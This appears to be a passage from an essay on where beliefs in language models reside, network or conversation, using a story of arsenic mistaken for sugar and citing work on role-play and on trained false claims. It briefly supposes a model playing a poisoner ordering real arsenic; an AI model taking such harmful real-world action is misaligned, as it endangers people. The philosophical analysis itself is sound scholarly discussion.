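Suppose a model is writing a story in which a woman puts arsenic from a jar in her tea because she thinks it is sugar. The character has a false belief, but the model must also keep track of what the jar really contains in order to write that she falls ill. The information that arsenic is poisonous probably comes from the network's training, and the model could also use it to write a doctor, a detective or a murderer. If the network has any belief here, this is the best candidate. The information that this jar contains arsenic is specific to the conversation. A user may have supplied it a few minutes ago, and a new conversation will start without it unless developers have given the model a memory.

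The assistant that answers users' questions is harder to classify, because it may be another character. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* holds that with a dialogue agent "it is role-play all the way down". But we usually contrast playing a role with speaking for oneself. When asked to answer from common sense, Slocum and colleagues' trained models, unlike the prompted ones, usually kept a false claim. Shanahan could reply that these models had merely switched to the role of an honest assistant, but a claim that persists when the role changes doesn't belong to just one character.

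It therefore seems best to attribute a belief to the network or the conversation according to where it persists as other things change. A claim that guides the model in every role and in new conversations belongs to the network, while one that guides several characters but disappears when the conversation ends belongs to the conversation. Many cases will be mixed, since Smolin and Wilder found that separate lines of reasoning by the same model agree only partly, and the models Geng and colleagues studied changed their views as a conversation went on.

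*Role-Play with Large Language Models* concedes that the difference between acting for oneself and playing someone who does begins to look "a little moot" when a model can affect the world, such as by sending emails. A model playing a poisoner could order real arsenic. The difference still matters to anyone trying to correct a mistake. If the false belief that a powder is safe exists only within one conversation, a user can correct it by telling the model. If the belief is stored in the network, it will return in the next conversation, and developers will have to retrain the model to remove it.
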